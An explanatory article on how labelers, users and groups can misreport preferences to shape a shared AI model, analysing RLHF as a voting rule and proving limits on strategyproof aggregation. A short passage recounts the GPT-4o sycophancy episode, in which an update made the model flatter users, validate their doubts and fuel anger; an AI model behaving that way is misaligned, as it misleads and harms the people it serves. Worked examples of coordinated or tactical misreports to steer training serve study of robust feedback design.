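# Strategic misreporting of preferences to an AI shared by many people

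## How many people's reports come to shape one AI

Developers teach an AI model what counts as a good answer by collecting people's judgments, and they usually combine many people's judgments into one model. The people or groups whose preferences the model ought to serve are its principals. A report is anything a principal tells the system, such as a comparison of two answers, a rating, a ranking or a written comment. Strategic misreporting means giving a report that differs from one's real preference to get a better outcome for oneself. Voters have long done this in elections, where it is called tactical voting, and principals can have reason to do it with a shared AI model too.

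Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the system averages their ratings. One of them thinks the answer deserves a 3 and correctly suspects that the other two will give it a 6. Honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6 average 5. If that person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think the answer deserves.

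This leaves the other two worse off, because the result is now two points from their view instead of one. They can exaggerate too. If both report 9, the average of 0, 9 and 9 is 6, which is exactly what they wanted, and the first person ends up worse off than if everyone had rated honestly. At that point nobody can do better by changing their rating, and none of the three ratings is honest. A developer reading the log would think the answer sharply divides people, when all three had fairly mild opinions of it.

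### Four channels

Paid labelers are the best-known source of reports. They compare or rate a model's answers for training, and companies have recruited them through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. If they split the work evenly, each supplied about one in forty of the judgments.

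Ordinary users send reports when they press thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI confirms in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses this feedback to train its models. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 added a training signal based on thumbs data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The model began to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. User ratings had also helped get the update released, because users in a small trial before the launch liked the new version. OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone rated dishonestly, but its account shows that ordinary users' clicks can contribute to a change in a widely used model's character, which would interest anyone thinking of misusing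 the button.

Groups can also share a model that a provider fine-tunes (trains further) for all of them at once. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of departments in one company and hospitals in one city with different specialisms, for which separate models would cost too much. Each group submits its number of members and a reward model, a function that scores answers by how much the group is likely to approve of them. The provider announces in advance how it will combine the submissions and what it will charge, so each group knows the rule before it reports and can put real effort into a single report.

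Finally, developers consult the public on written rules of conduct. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Constitutional AI is one established way to turn such a text into behaviour. A second language model judges pairs of answers against the written principles, and the resulting comparisons serve as training data. One sentence in the text can then settle a very large number of comparisons, so a successful comment on the text has more reach than a click.

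### From comparisons to a trained model

Paid comparisons shape a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a model that has learned to write by predicting text and, usually, by imitating good example answers. They have it produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a labeler which is better. Some developers instead have the labeler rank several answers, then split the ranking into pairs.

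Next they fit a reward model to these choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the scores have to account for the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The chance that a labeler picks A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(chosen answer's score − rejected answer's score))), which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Because the reward model is normally a neural network, it can also score answers that no labeler saw.

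In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr). Here r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. A one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 148 when β is 5. A small distortion in the scores, such as one caused by a misreport, can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot.

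### Where the combining happens

None of these steps requires anyone to decide how to weigh one labeler's view against another's, because the fitting determines it. A standard reward model has one score per answer and no information about who made which comparison, so it cannot distinguish conflict between people from hesitation within each person. For example, if 70% of labelers firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, the fit gives A a lead of 0.85 points. It would give the same lead if every labeler leaned slightly towards A and picked it seven times in ten.

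Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when one reward model is fitted to many people's comparisons, the aggregation rule (the procedure that turns many reports into one model or one decision) is the Borda count. This eighteenth-century voting rule scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against a random rival equals its observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the model's scores rank the answers by observed win rate. The match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models share parameters across all answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where such a model ranks two answers in the opposite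 order from every labeler.

An example by Conitzer and colleagues, in which 23 voters rank three options, shows how much the rule matters. The voters can be read as labelers and the options as answers.

| | 4 labelers | 4 labelers | 9 labelers | 4 labelers | 2 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | A | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | B | A |

Under Borda, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, which drops the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest one when they form a cycle, B wins. Many developers treat dissent as noise and take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's,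 which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Here each answer wins one, so the result is a three-way tie.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) concludes that the penalty formula is the voting rule, and it provides formulas for several rules so that a developer can choose one on purpose. The other channels combine reports in their own ways. OpenAI sets relative weights for its various training signals. In Sun and colleagues' model, a fine-tuning provider adds up the groups' satisfaction, weighted by group size, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial model. In a consultation, whoever edits the rules after reading the responses does the combining, perhaps without a fixed procedure.

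People can also have good reasons to misreport when nobody chose the rule that combines their reports. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while the poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. Each comparison records which answer a student preferred but not how much it mattered, so students can convey the stakes only by misreporting their preferences in other comparisons.

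### Strategyproof and approximately strategyproof rules

The formal definitions need a measure of what each principal really wants. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the average score that a model's answers would get from principal i's own private scoring function. Call this u_i. It stands for the preference, and the labels that i hands in are the report. Social welfare is then the average of u_1 to u_k over all k principals. (Some authors use the sum.)

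Let f be the aggregation rule, D_i the honest report of principal i, D′_i any false one, and D_others whatever everyone else reports. The rule is strategyproof if, for every principal and every possible D′_i and D_others,

u_i(f(D_i, D_others)) ≥ u_i(f(D′_i, D_others))

Because labeling involves chance, both sides of the inequality are averages. Economists call a rule that satisfies it dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Under such a rule, honest labelers don't need to guess what the others are doing. The inequality permits ties, so a rule that ignores all reports satisfies it but is useless. Useful rules that satisfy it are hard to find because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, voters can sometimes gain by voting falsely under any reasonable voting rule.

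Kleine Buening and colleagues define a misreport as consistently labeling as if one had different preferences. This matters to an auditor because a single odd label does not count as a misreport, since it may be an ordinary slip or the correction of one.

Since the strict property is so demanding, much of the work settles for a weaker one. A rule is approximately strategyproof, or ε-strategyproof, if misreporting can never gain anyone more than a stated amount ε:

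u_i(f(D_i, D_others)) ≥ u_i(f(D′_i, D_others)) − ε

With an average of ratings from 0 to 10, for example, one person among k can move the result by at most 10/k points and so cannot gain more than that. The bound is 3.3 points with three raters, 0.25 with forty and 0.01 with a thousand. Even if this maximum gain, ε, is small, people may not stay honest, because a false rating takes no more effort than a true one, and someone who cares enough may lie for a hundredth of a point.

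### Kinds of misreport

The opening example involves overstating the strength of a preference. This works slightly differently when the system rescales reports. Sun and colleagues require every submitted reward model to have no negative values and a fixed total or maximum, so a group cannot multiply all its scores by ten. It can still polarise them by lowering its score for the answer it likes least and, under a fixed total, moving those points to its favourite.

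Burying a rival means ranking the strongest competitor below answers one actually likes less. Nine labelers in the table prefer B, then C, then A. Under Borda, B loses to C by one point. If two of the nine falsely put C last, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. If only one does this, B and C tie. If five or more do, the tactic backfires and A wins, the result all nine like least.

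For that reason, burying often calls for the next kind of misreport, acting together. Three people with a plan can succeed where nine acting separately may fail. A coordinated campaign, in which many accounts follow a common plan to move an outcome, can also work when each member's own effect is negligible, so it can defeat a rule whose ε is tiny. Neither inequality above rules this out, since both consider one person changing a report while everyone else's reports stay the same.

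A group can overstate its size. In the fine-tuning model, a department that claims 40 members when it has 20 doubles the weight of its preferences without changing any scores. One person can similarly gain weight by taking part under several identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by doing this, and they note that the property matters for voting over the internet but not at a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. In both cases the stated preferences may be sincere even though the head count is false. A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof, because voting for the answer one likes less never helps, but it still gives three votes to a person with three accounts.

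### Careless labelers and saboteurs

Labels can also be wrong for reasons other than strategy. A bored labeler who clicks at random does limited damage. If the random clicks fall evenly on all the answers, they pull every win rate towards one half in the same proportion and don't change the Borda order. Lazy habits, such as always choosing the longer answer, do more harm because they push the results in one direction. Some people also misreport in good faith because they misunderstand what the system does with their answers.

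Saboteurs, by contrast, want the model to be worse and don't care which answer wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish strategic misreporting from the problem studied in research on corrupted data, which assumes that someone has tampered with a certain fraction of the labels and looks for training methods that still work. A better rule can remove the gain from lying, which leaves people who lie for gain no reason to continue. This doesn't deter saboteurs, because they never wanted the gain, but limiting how far anyone's labels can move the model helps.

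*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A rating of 0 in the log could come from any of them, or from someone who honestly hated the answer, and it is hard to tell afterward which. But a designer can work out beforehand whether the rule for combining ratings would reward a false 0.

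## Checking whether a rule rewards misreporting

A designer can check a rule before anyone has used it, because the check needs no record of past behaviour. The check has the same four steps for paid labels, fine-tuning submissions and votes on a public leaderboard.

1. Write down exactly how reports become an outcome. Include everything a person or group submits (in shared fine-tuning, the head count as well as the scores), the way ties break, and whether the finished model always gives its top-scoring answer or varies its answers.
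2. Assume some real preferences for everyone, and fix what everyone except one person reports.
3. Try many different reports for that person and work out the outcome of each.
4. Score each outcome by the person's real preferences and compare it with the outcome of an honest report. Then work out what the others gain or lose, again by their real preferences.

The auditor then repeats this for other people and other preferences. In some trials the other people should lie too, because under a strategyproof rule no one gains by lying, whatever the others report.

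Researchers who design auctions call the largest gain that a person can get from lying their regret. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, define it for bidders, and in the notation used above it becomes

regret_i = max over D′_i of u_i(f(D′_i, D_others)) − u_i(f(D_i, D_others))

Regret is never negative, because the honest report is one of the reports a person can choose. A rule is strategyproof if regret is zero for every person in every case. Otherwise, the largest regret for any person in any case is the smallest ε for which the rule is ε-strategyproof.

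### Two labelers and two answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Each answer is described by numbers called features, and each labeler has a weight for every feature. A labeler's satisfaction with an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that labeler's weight. Suppose the two features are thoroughness and friendliness. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0), so b is more thorough but not at all friendly. Labeler 1 cares only about thoroughness and labeler 2 only about friendliness.

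The method under test is Pessimistic Social Welfare. It fits a separate reward model to each labeler's comparisons, adds the models up and picks the answer with the highest total. (The pessimism is a markdown for answers with little data behind them. The example assumes plentiful data, so the markdown disappears.)

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, real weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
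| Labeler 2, real weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Real total** | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with the false report** | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The method selects a if the reports are honest, and b if labeler 1 pretends to dislike friendliness. The misreport raises labeler 1's real satisfaction from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 0, so the real total falls from 1 to 3/4.

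Labelers don't enter weights directly, so labeler 1 has to lie through choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labeler 1 would pick b over a 56% of the time if honest and 68% of the time if pretending to have weights (1, −1). The difference would be hard to spot in a log. Rescaling every labeler's weights to the same Euclidean length doesn't stop the lie from working, because the false report becomes about (0.71, −0.71) and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

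The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the answer that gives the least satisfied labeler the most. In this example, labeler 2's real weights are (1/2, 1/2). Honest reports select answer a, which gives both labelers 1/2. When labeler 1 reports (1, −1), answer a appears to give that labeler 0, so the method selects b. Labeler 1 again gets 3/4, and labeler 2 drops to 3/8. The real total rises from 1 to 9/8, but the worst-off labeler, whom the method is meant to protect, gets less. An auditor should therefore measure the damage against the designer's goal as well as the total.

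### How one labeler can ruin the result

The loss can also be much larger than a quarter, because Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can make Pessimistic Social Welfare perform almost arbitrarily badly. Their example adds a third feature that nobody cares about, such as how much an answer rhymes.

Suppose a rule accepts weights up to an overall length of 1 from each of eleven labelers. Ten labelers care mildly about thoroughness, with a weight of 0.1 each, and labeler 1 cares only about friendliness, with a weight of 1. Answer a is only thorough, with features (thoroughness, friendliness, rhyming) of about (0.9999, 0, 0). Answer b is barely friendly but rhymes throughout, with features of about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). Honest reports give a total of 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b, so the rule selects a, which has no value to labeler 1.

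Labeler 1 now claims to care only about rhyme, with weights (0, 0, 1). Answer b's reported total rises to 0.99995, narrowly beating a's. Labeler 1 actually gains 0.01, but the other ten lose everything, and the real total falls by 99%. Making b even less friendly brings the loss closer to 100%.

The lie succeeds because no honest report mentions rhyme, so nothing offsets the false claim about it, and because the rule lets one person report a preference as strong as the other ten people's combined. If those ten cared at full strength, a's total would be about 10 and the lie would fail. How close a real system comes to this worst case depends on how far the rule lets one person's reported strength exceed a typical labeler's.

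The example also shows why the fourth step covers everyone else. Labeler 1's regret is only 0.01, so a designer who looked only at regret might call the rule nearly safe here.

### Why pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Both of those methods keep track of who made each comparison, whereas ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this pooled training follows the Borda count, so an auditor can test it as a voting rule.

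The proof turns on what happens when the fit nudges one answer's score. Raising A's score slightly changes the total penalty in proportion to the wins that the model predicts for A minus the wins that A actually had. The fit settles where no nudge helps, so for every answer A, with both sums running over all its rivals c,

sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(c)))) = sum of the share of people who prefer A to c

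The right-hand side is A's Borda score divided by the number of voters. Suppose B had a higher Borda score than A but a fitted score no higher than A's. The model would then predict that B does no better than A against any other rival and wins at most half of its contests with A. B's predicted wins could therefore not exceed A's. This contradicts the equation, because B's actual wins do exceed A's. So the fitted scores must follow the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this still holds if training adds the usual small penalty on large scores.

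Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Under Borda, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins even though most voters rank A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern, with colours as the options, to argue that RLHF can go against what a group wants.

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these voters puts B about 0.31 points ahead of A:

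| | Voters' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong, but each option's predictions add up to the correct total: 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B (40% plus 100% in the results, 58% plus 82% in the predictions). With one score per option, the model cannot match every contest, so it matches each option's total, and B's unanimous win over C makes up for its loss to A.

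A supporter of A can exploit this by reporting A, C, B, which lowers B to 6 points and raises C to 3. A and B then tie at 6, and an alphabetical tie-break makes A the winner. The voter gets their first choice instead of their second, and the two voters who wanted B get the option they like least. If a coin toss settles ties instead, the lie gives the voter an even chance of A, with B otherwise. If voters compare pairs of options instead of ranking them, the voter needs to lie only when comparing B with C. An auditor who checked only the comparisons involving A, the option that benefits, would find every label honest.

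The voter in this example knows how everyone else voted, but a labeler usually doesn't. To test how much that matters, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote tactically against eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's real preferences and partial information about the other votes, such as the number of first places for each candidate, and learned which ranking to submit. With limited information, the networks could still manipulate Borda easily but had little success against instant runoff. A voter with full information could often exploit instant runoff too. The least manipulable methods overall were two that always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one. In the five-voter example,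 such a method elects A, and the voter has no reason to lie.

These results apply to small panels. Holliday and colleagues point out that a single voter can almost never change an election with thousands of voters. A large pool of labelers is therefore at greater risk from people misreporting together than from one person misreporting alone.

All of this assumes that the model gives its top-scoring answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that if the model chooses each of two answers about as often as the labelers did, pooled RLHF can act like a lottery among labelers, in which no one gains by lying. This is compatible with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because in their examples the model always gives the answer that the method rates best.

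### When each comparison has one label

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the model learns what share of people prefer each answer. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply that real comparisons usually get only one label, because a second would double the cost. They assume that every pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label, and they allow the choices to form a cycle. Each recorded share is then 0% or 100%, and an answer's Borda score is the number of pairs it won. They prove that, in this setting, an answer that wins all its comparisons always gets the top score, and that if the choices form a consistent ranking, the fitted model reproduces that ranking.

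The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" in each pair is one person. It also covers only how well the scores match the labels, not whether the labels are honest. Suppose one of the two B supporters compares A with B and picks B, an A supporter compares A with C and picks A, and a second A supporter compares B with C. If the second A supporter honestly picks B, B has two wins and the top score. If they falsely pick C, each option has one win, and the alphabetical tie-break again selects A, their favorite.

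Some data sets leave less room for misreporting. Xiao and colleagues cite an account by OpenAI in which one labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. That labeler alone decides the order for the prompt, so an honest ranking already puts their favourite on top. They could gain from misreporting only through its effect on other prompts, but that effect may be considerable. If a thousand prompts each offer a blunt answer and a tactful one, a neural reward model will probably learn how often labelers chose bluntness overall, so the shares matter again even though each pair has only one label.

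Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair, which yields Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule protects A in the five-voter example but is not strategyproof either. In the three-way tie among the earlier 23 labelers, A beats B by only 12 to 11. If one of the four labelers who rank A, B, C puts B ahead of A instead, B beats both rivals and wins outright, and that labeler no longer faces a one-in-three chance of C.

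Which result applies depends on the data and the model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features cannot reproduce the Borda count. An auditor should therefore test the actual reward model and labeling scheme, and use the voting rule to help choose which lies to try first.

### What a search can miss

With three options and five voters, a computer can check every possible false ranking. There are 6 possible rankings, so the voters' real preferences can combine in 7,776 ways. For each combination, each of the 5 voters has 5 false rankings to test, which makes 194,400 checks if the others are honest. With ten options, one voter alone has more than 3.6 million possible rankings. If voters report weights instead, which can take any value, an auditor has to search for good lies and may miss the best one.

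*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a search can underestimate regret in neural networks that run auctions. The usual search starts from random false bids and adjusts them in small steps towards a higher gain. One network, RegretFormer, had an estimated regret of about 0.005 under its own developers' search settings, which used a single starting point. Under another network's settings, with 300 starting points and much finer steps, the estimate was 0.144, or 28 times as high. More thorough searches can also take much longer. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search estimated another network's regret at 0.00015, and a 217-hour search estimated it at 0.00524.

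One suggested safeguard, which takes little compute, is to change one part of the report at a time and record the largest gain. The true regret is at least that large, so a fuller search that finds a smaller gain has failed. In the example with two labelers, this check would catch the lie, because only the weight on friendliness changes. It would miss the lie about rhyme, because Labeler 1's honest report already uses the full length that the rule allows, so that lie has to lower one weight while raising another.

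Finding one false report that gets a person a better outcome than the truth would proves that the rule rewards misreporting. If a search finds no such report, the designer still needs a mathematical proof covering every possible report to show that none exists. An and Du describe tools that attempt such proofs for trained auction networks, so far only in restricted settings.

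## What no aggregation rule can guarantee

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, limits a designer's ability to find a rule that never rewards lying. It applies to rules that use people's rankings of some options to choose one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, people may submit any ranking, and no one can ever gain by submitting a false one, then the rule is dictatorial, which means that it always picks the same person's first choice.

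In symbols, k people submit rankings R_1 to R_k of at least three options, and f(R_1, …, R_k) is the winner. The theorem has two premises:

- Unanimity: if every ranking has option a on top, then f(R_1, …, R_k) = a.
- Strategyproofness: for every person i, every false ranking R′_i and every set of rankings R_others from the other people, R_i places f(R_i, R_others) at least as high as f(R′_i, R_others).

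It follows that there is one person d such that, for every combination of rankings,

f(R_1, …, R_k) = the top option in R_d

Unanimity is a mild demand, since a rule without it could reject an answer that everyone likes best. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires at least three options because a majority vote between two is strategyproof. It doesn't cover rules that charge or pay people as well as picking a winner. Any rule that treats two or more people alike is not dictatorial, so Borda, Copeland, instant runoff and ranked pairs all reward lying in some situation.

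### A proof for two labelers and three answers

The small case shows why the theorem is true. The proof uses three consequences of the premises.

Suppose no labeler can gain by misreporting. If A wins when a labeler ranks it last, then A must still win whatever that labeler reports instead. Otherwise, a labeler who really ranks A last could get a better result by misreporting.

If no labeler can gain by misreporting and option A wins, A still wins after one labeler switches to a ranking with A on top. Otherwise, a labeler who really held the new ranking could submit the old one and get A.

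An answer cannot win if both labelers rank the same other answer above it. Suppose C won although both rank B above C. Let each labeler in turn move B to the top and leave the rest in order. Neither move changes how C compares with A or B in that labeler's ranking. If a move changed the winner from C to something else, a labeler whose true ranking was one of the two, before or after the move, would gain by submitting the other. So C must keep winning. But B is now at the top of both rankings, so this contradicts unanimity.

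The proof then takes four steps.

1. Labeler 1 reports A, B, C and labeler 2 reports B, A, C. C cannot win, because both rank A above it. Suppose A wins. (If B wins, the same argument works with the labelers' roles exchanged.)
2. Labeler 2 changes to B, C, A. C cannot win, because both rank B above it. B cannot win either, because a labeler who really ranks B, A, C would then gain from the change. So A still wins, although labeler 2 ranks it last.
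3. Because A wins from last place, nothing labeler 2 reports can stop it. It also keeps winning if labeler 1 swaps B and C below it. Labeler 1 can therefore always get A by ranking it first.
4. The same reasoning works for any two answers. If labeler 1 puts C first and labeler 2 puts B first, then either labeler 1 can always get C or labeler 2 can always get B. Labeler 2 cannot have that power over B, because A and B would both have to win whenever labeler 1 put A first and labeler 2 put B first. So labeler 1 can always get C. Exchanging B and C in this argument shows that labeler 1 can always get B too, and is a dictator.

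*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof of the theorem for any number of people. A group is decisive if an option wins whenever every member ranks it first. By unanimity, the group of all people is decisive. Ninjbat shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step eventually leaves one decisive person.

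### Rules that use chance

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt with different probabilities, so it need not have a single winner. Gibbard studied such rules in 1977. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) explains his result that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. A unilateral rule uses only one fixed person's ranking, though it need not pick that person's favourite and might instead toss a coin between their top two options. A duple rule lets only two fixed options win, for example by a majority vote between them.

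Some rules in this family are usable. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) describes one that draws the winner at random, with each option's chance proportional to its points. For the five voters from the previous section, three of whom rank A, B, C and two B, C, A, the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 become chances of 40%, 47% and 13%. A supporter of A who falsely reports A, C, B no longer helps A, because the lie only moves about 7 percentage points of probability from B to C, the option that voter likes least. The rule belongs to Gibbard's family because it is equivalent to drawing a random voter, then picking their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3.

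The drawback is that C wins 13% of the time, although all five voters rank B above it. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) notes that, by a corollary of Gibbard's theorem, the only strategyproof rules that never choose an option everyone ranks below another are random dictatorships, which draw one person by lottery and follow that person's report.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also calculate how much social welfare a lottery must give up to be strategyproof, on a scale where each voter's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. With three options and many voters, picking a random voter's favourite guarantees only about half of the best possible total. The best strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. As the number of options m grows, the most that such lotteries can guarantee falls at least as fast as m^(−2/3), so eight times as many options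 cut this ceiling to a quarter. These are worst cases, but a language model can choose among an enormous number of answers, so the ceiling could be very low.

### Linked questions

Some channels collect answers to several questions, and those answers constrain each other. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) gives the example of a court that may convict only if the defendant committed the act and was sane.

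| | Committed the act | Sane | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The court could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the verdict, which would be guilty. Judge 1, who thinks the defendant is innocent, can then change the verdict to not guilty by falsely answering that the defendant was insane, which changes the majority on sanity. A public consultation has the same structure if it asks whether a type of request is dangerous, whether most people who make it have good reasons, and whether the model should refuse it.

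*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves a theorem similar to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's for such problems. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives a newer version that applies to numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no answers. It covers problems in which three or more questions jointly constrain each other, as in the court. No rule for these problems can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of answers, always return a consistent set, treat people equally, treat two rival positions equally, and never reward misreporting.

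Whether a rule rewards lying depends on what counts as a reward. Dietrich and List count any change that brings the result closer to a person's view on one question, even if it moves the result further away on another. Judge 1 gains in this sense, getting the preferred verdict but losing agreement on sanity. Dokow and Falik show that if a gain on one question counts only when the person loses nothing on the others, there are always rules that treat everyone alike and never reward lying. The impossibility therefore matters most when participants care about one question far more than the rest, as single-issue campaigners do.

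The pairwise comparisons in a ranking of answers are linked, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that voters want the final ranking to agree with theirs on as many pairs as possible. With three options, a strategyproof rule exists that treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. Lederer proves that no such rule exists for four options if the number of voters is a multiple of four, or for five or more options if the number of voters is even. Leaderboard designers therefore can't rule out strategic misreporting by publishing a whole ranking instead of a winner. A computer found the core of the proof, and a proof-checking program verified the theorem.

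### The 1/k bound for RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the theorem to RLHF by constructing a training problem that works like an election. It has one prompt and a fixed set of answers, and each answer has its own feature, so labelers' weights can express any ranking. On this problem, a strategyproof training method would be a strategyproof voting rule. If the method doesn't use chance, either one labeler's favourite always wins or only two fixed answers can ever win, and both can lead to bad outcomes.

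Suppose ten labelers each have a satisfaction with an answer between 0 and 1, and labeler 1 alone decides. Answer A is worth 1 to labeler 1 and 0 to the other nine. Answer B is worth 0.99 to labeler 1 and 1 to everyone else. The method has to give answer A, for a total satisfaction of 1, although B would have produced 9.99. If the method can instead choose only between two fixed answers, all ten labelers may value a third answer at 1 and both fixed answers at almost 0, so the total is almost 0 out of a possible 10.

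With k labelers, a strategyproof method can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible social welfare in the worst case. More data doesn't help, because this limit holds even if the method learns every reported preference perfectly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to randomized methods, but this part of their proof treats all of Gibbard's unilateral rules as dictatorial. In their example, each labeler has a different favourite answer, and all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Tossing a coin between one labeler's top two answers is strategyproof and, with ten labelers, would reach about 55% of the best possible total.

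A different example shows that the 1/k ceiling still holds for rules that choose answers partly by chance. Suppose each of ten labelers wants a different answer and gets a value of 0.01 from it and nothing from the others. The chances of the ten answers add up to at most 100%, so at least one labeler's answer has a chance of 10% or less. Now suppose that this labeler gets 1 from it instead. A strategyproof rule cannot raise the answer's chance, because the labeler would then have had reason to claim a value of 1 when the real one was 0.01. Always giving this labeler's answer would produce a total value of 1, but the rule produces an expected total of at most 0.109. As the value the other nine labelers get from their answers shrinks towards zero, this maximum approaches one tenth.

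### Strengths and restricted preferences

Many channels collect ratings instead of rankings, but the extra information doesn't help a rule that doesn't use chance. Suppose two sets of ratings put the answers in the same order but lead to different winners. Anyone with that order would submit whichever set gives the winner they prefer, whatever their real ratings were. A strategyproof rule of this kind must therefore ignore everything in the ratings except the order.

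Ratings can help a little if the rule uses chance. For three options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe a strategyproof lottery that uses one random voter's scores. It guarantees more than 66% of the highest possible total score, which is more than any strategyproof lottery based on rankings alone can guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still an open problem to describe all the lotteries that are strategyproof for people who weigh chances by how strongly they prefer each option.

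A stronger objection is that real preferences are not arbitrary. If answers differ only in length, for example, each person probably has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black described these "single-peaked" preferences in 1948. Menton and Singh (2018), in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*, explain that single-peaked preferences allow strategyproof rules that are not dictatorial, such as picking the median of people's ideal points. But everyone's preferences have to be single-peaked along the same dimension, and answers usually differ in tone, accuracy and caution as well as length.

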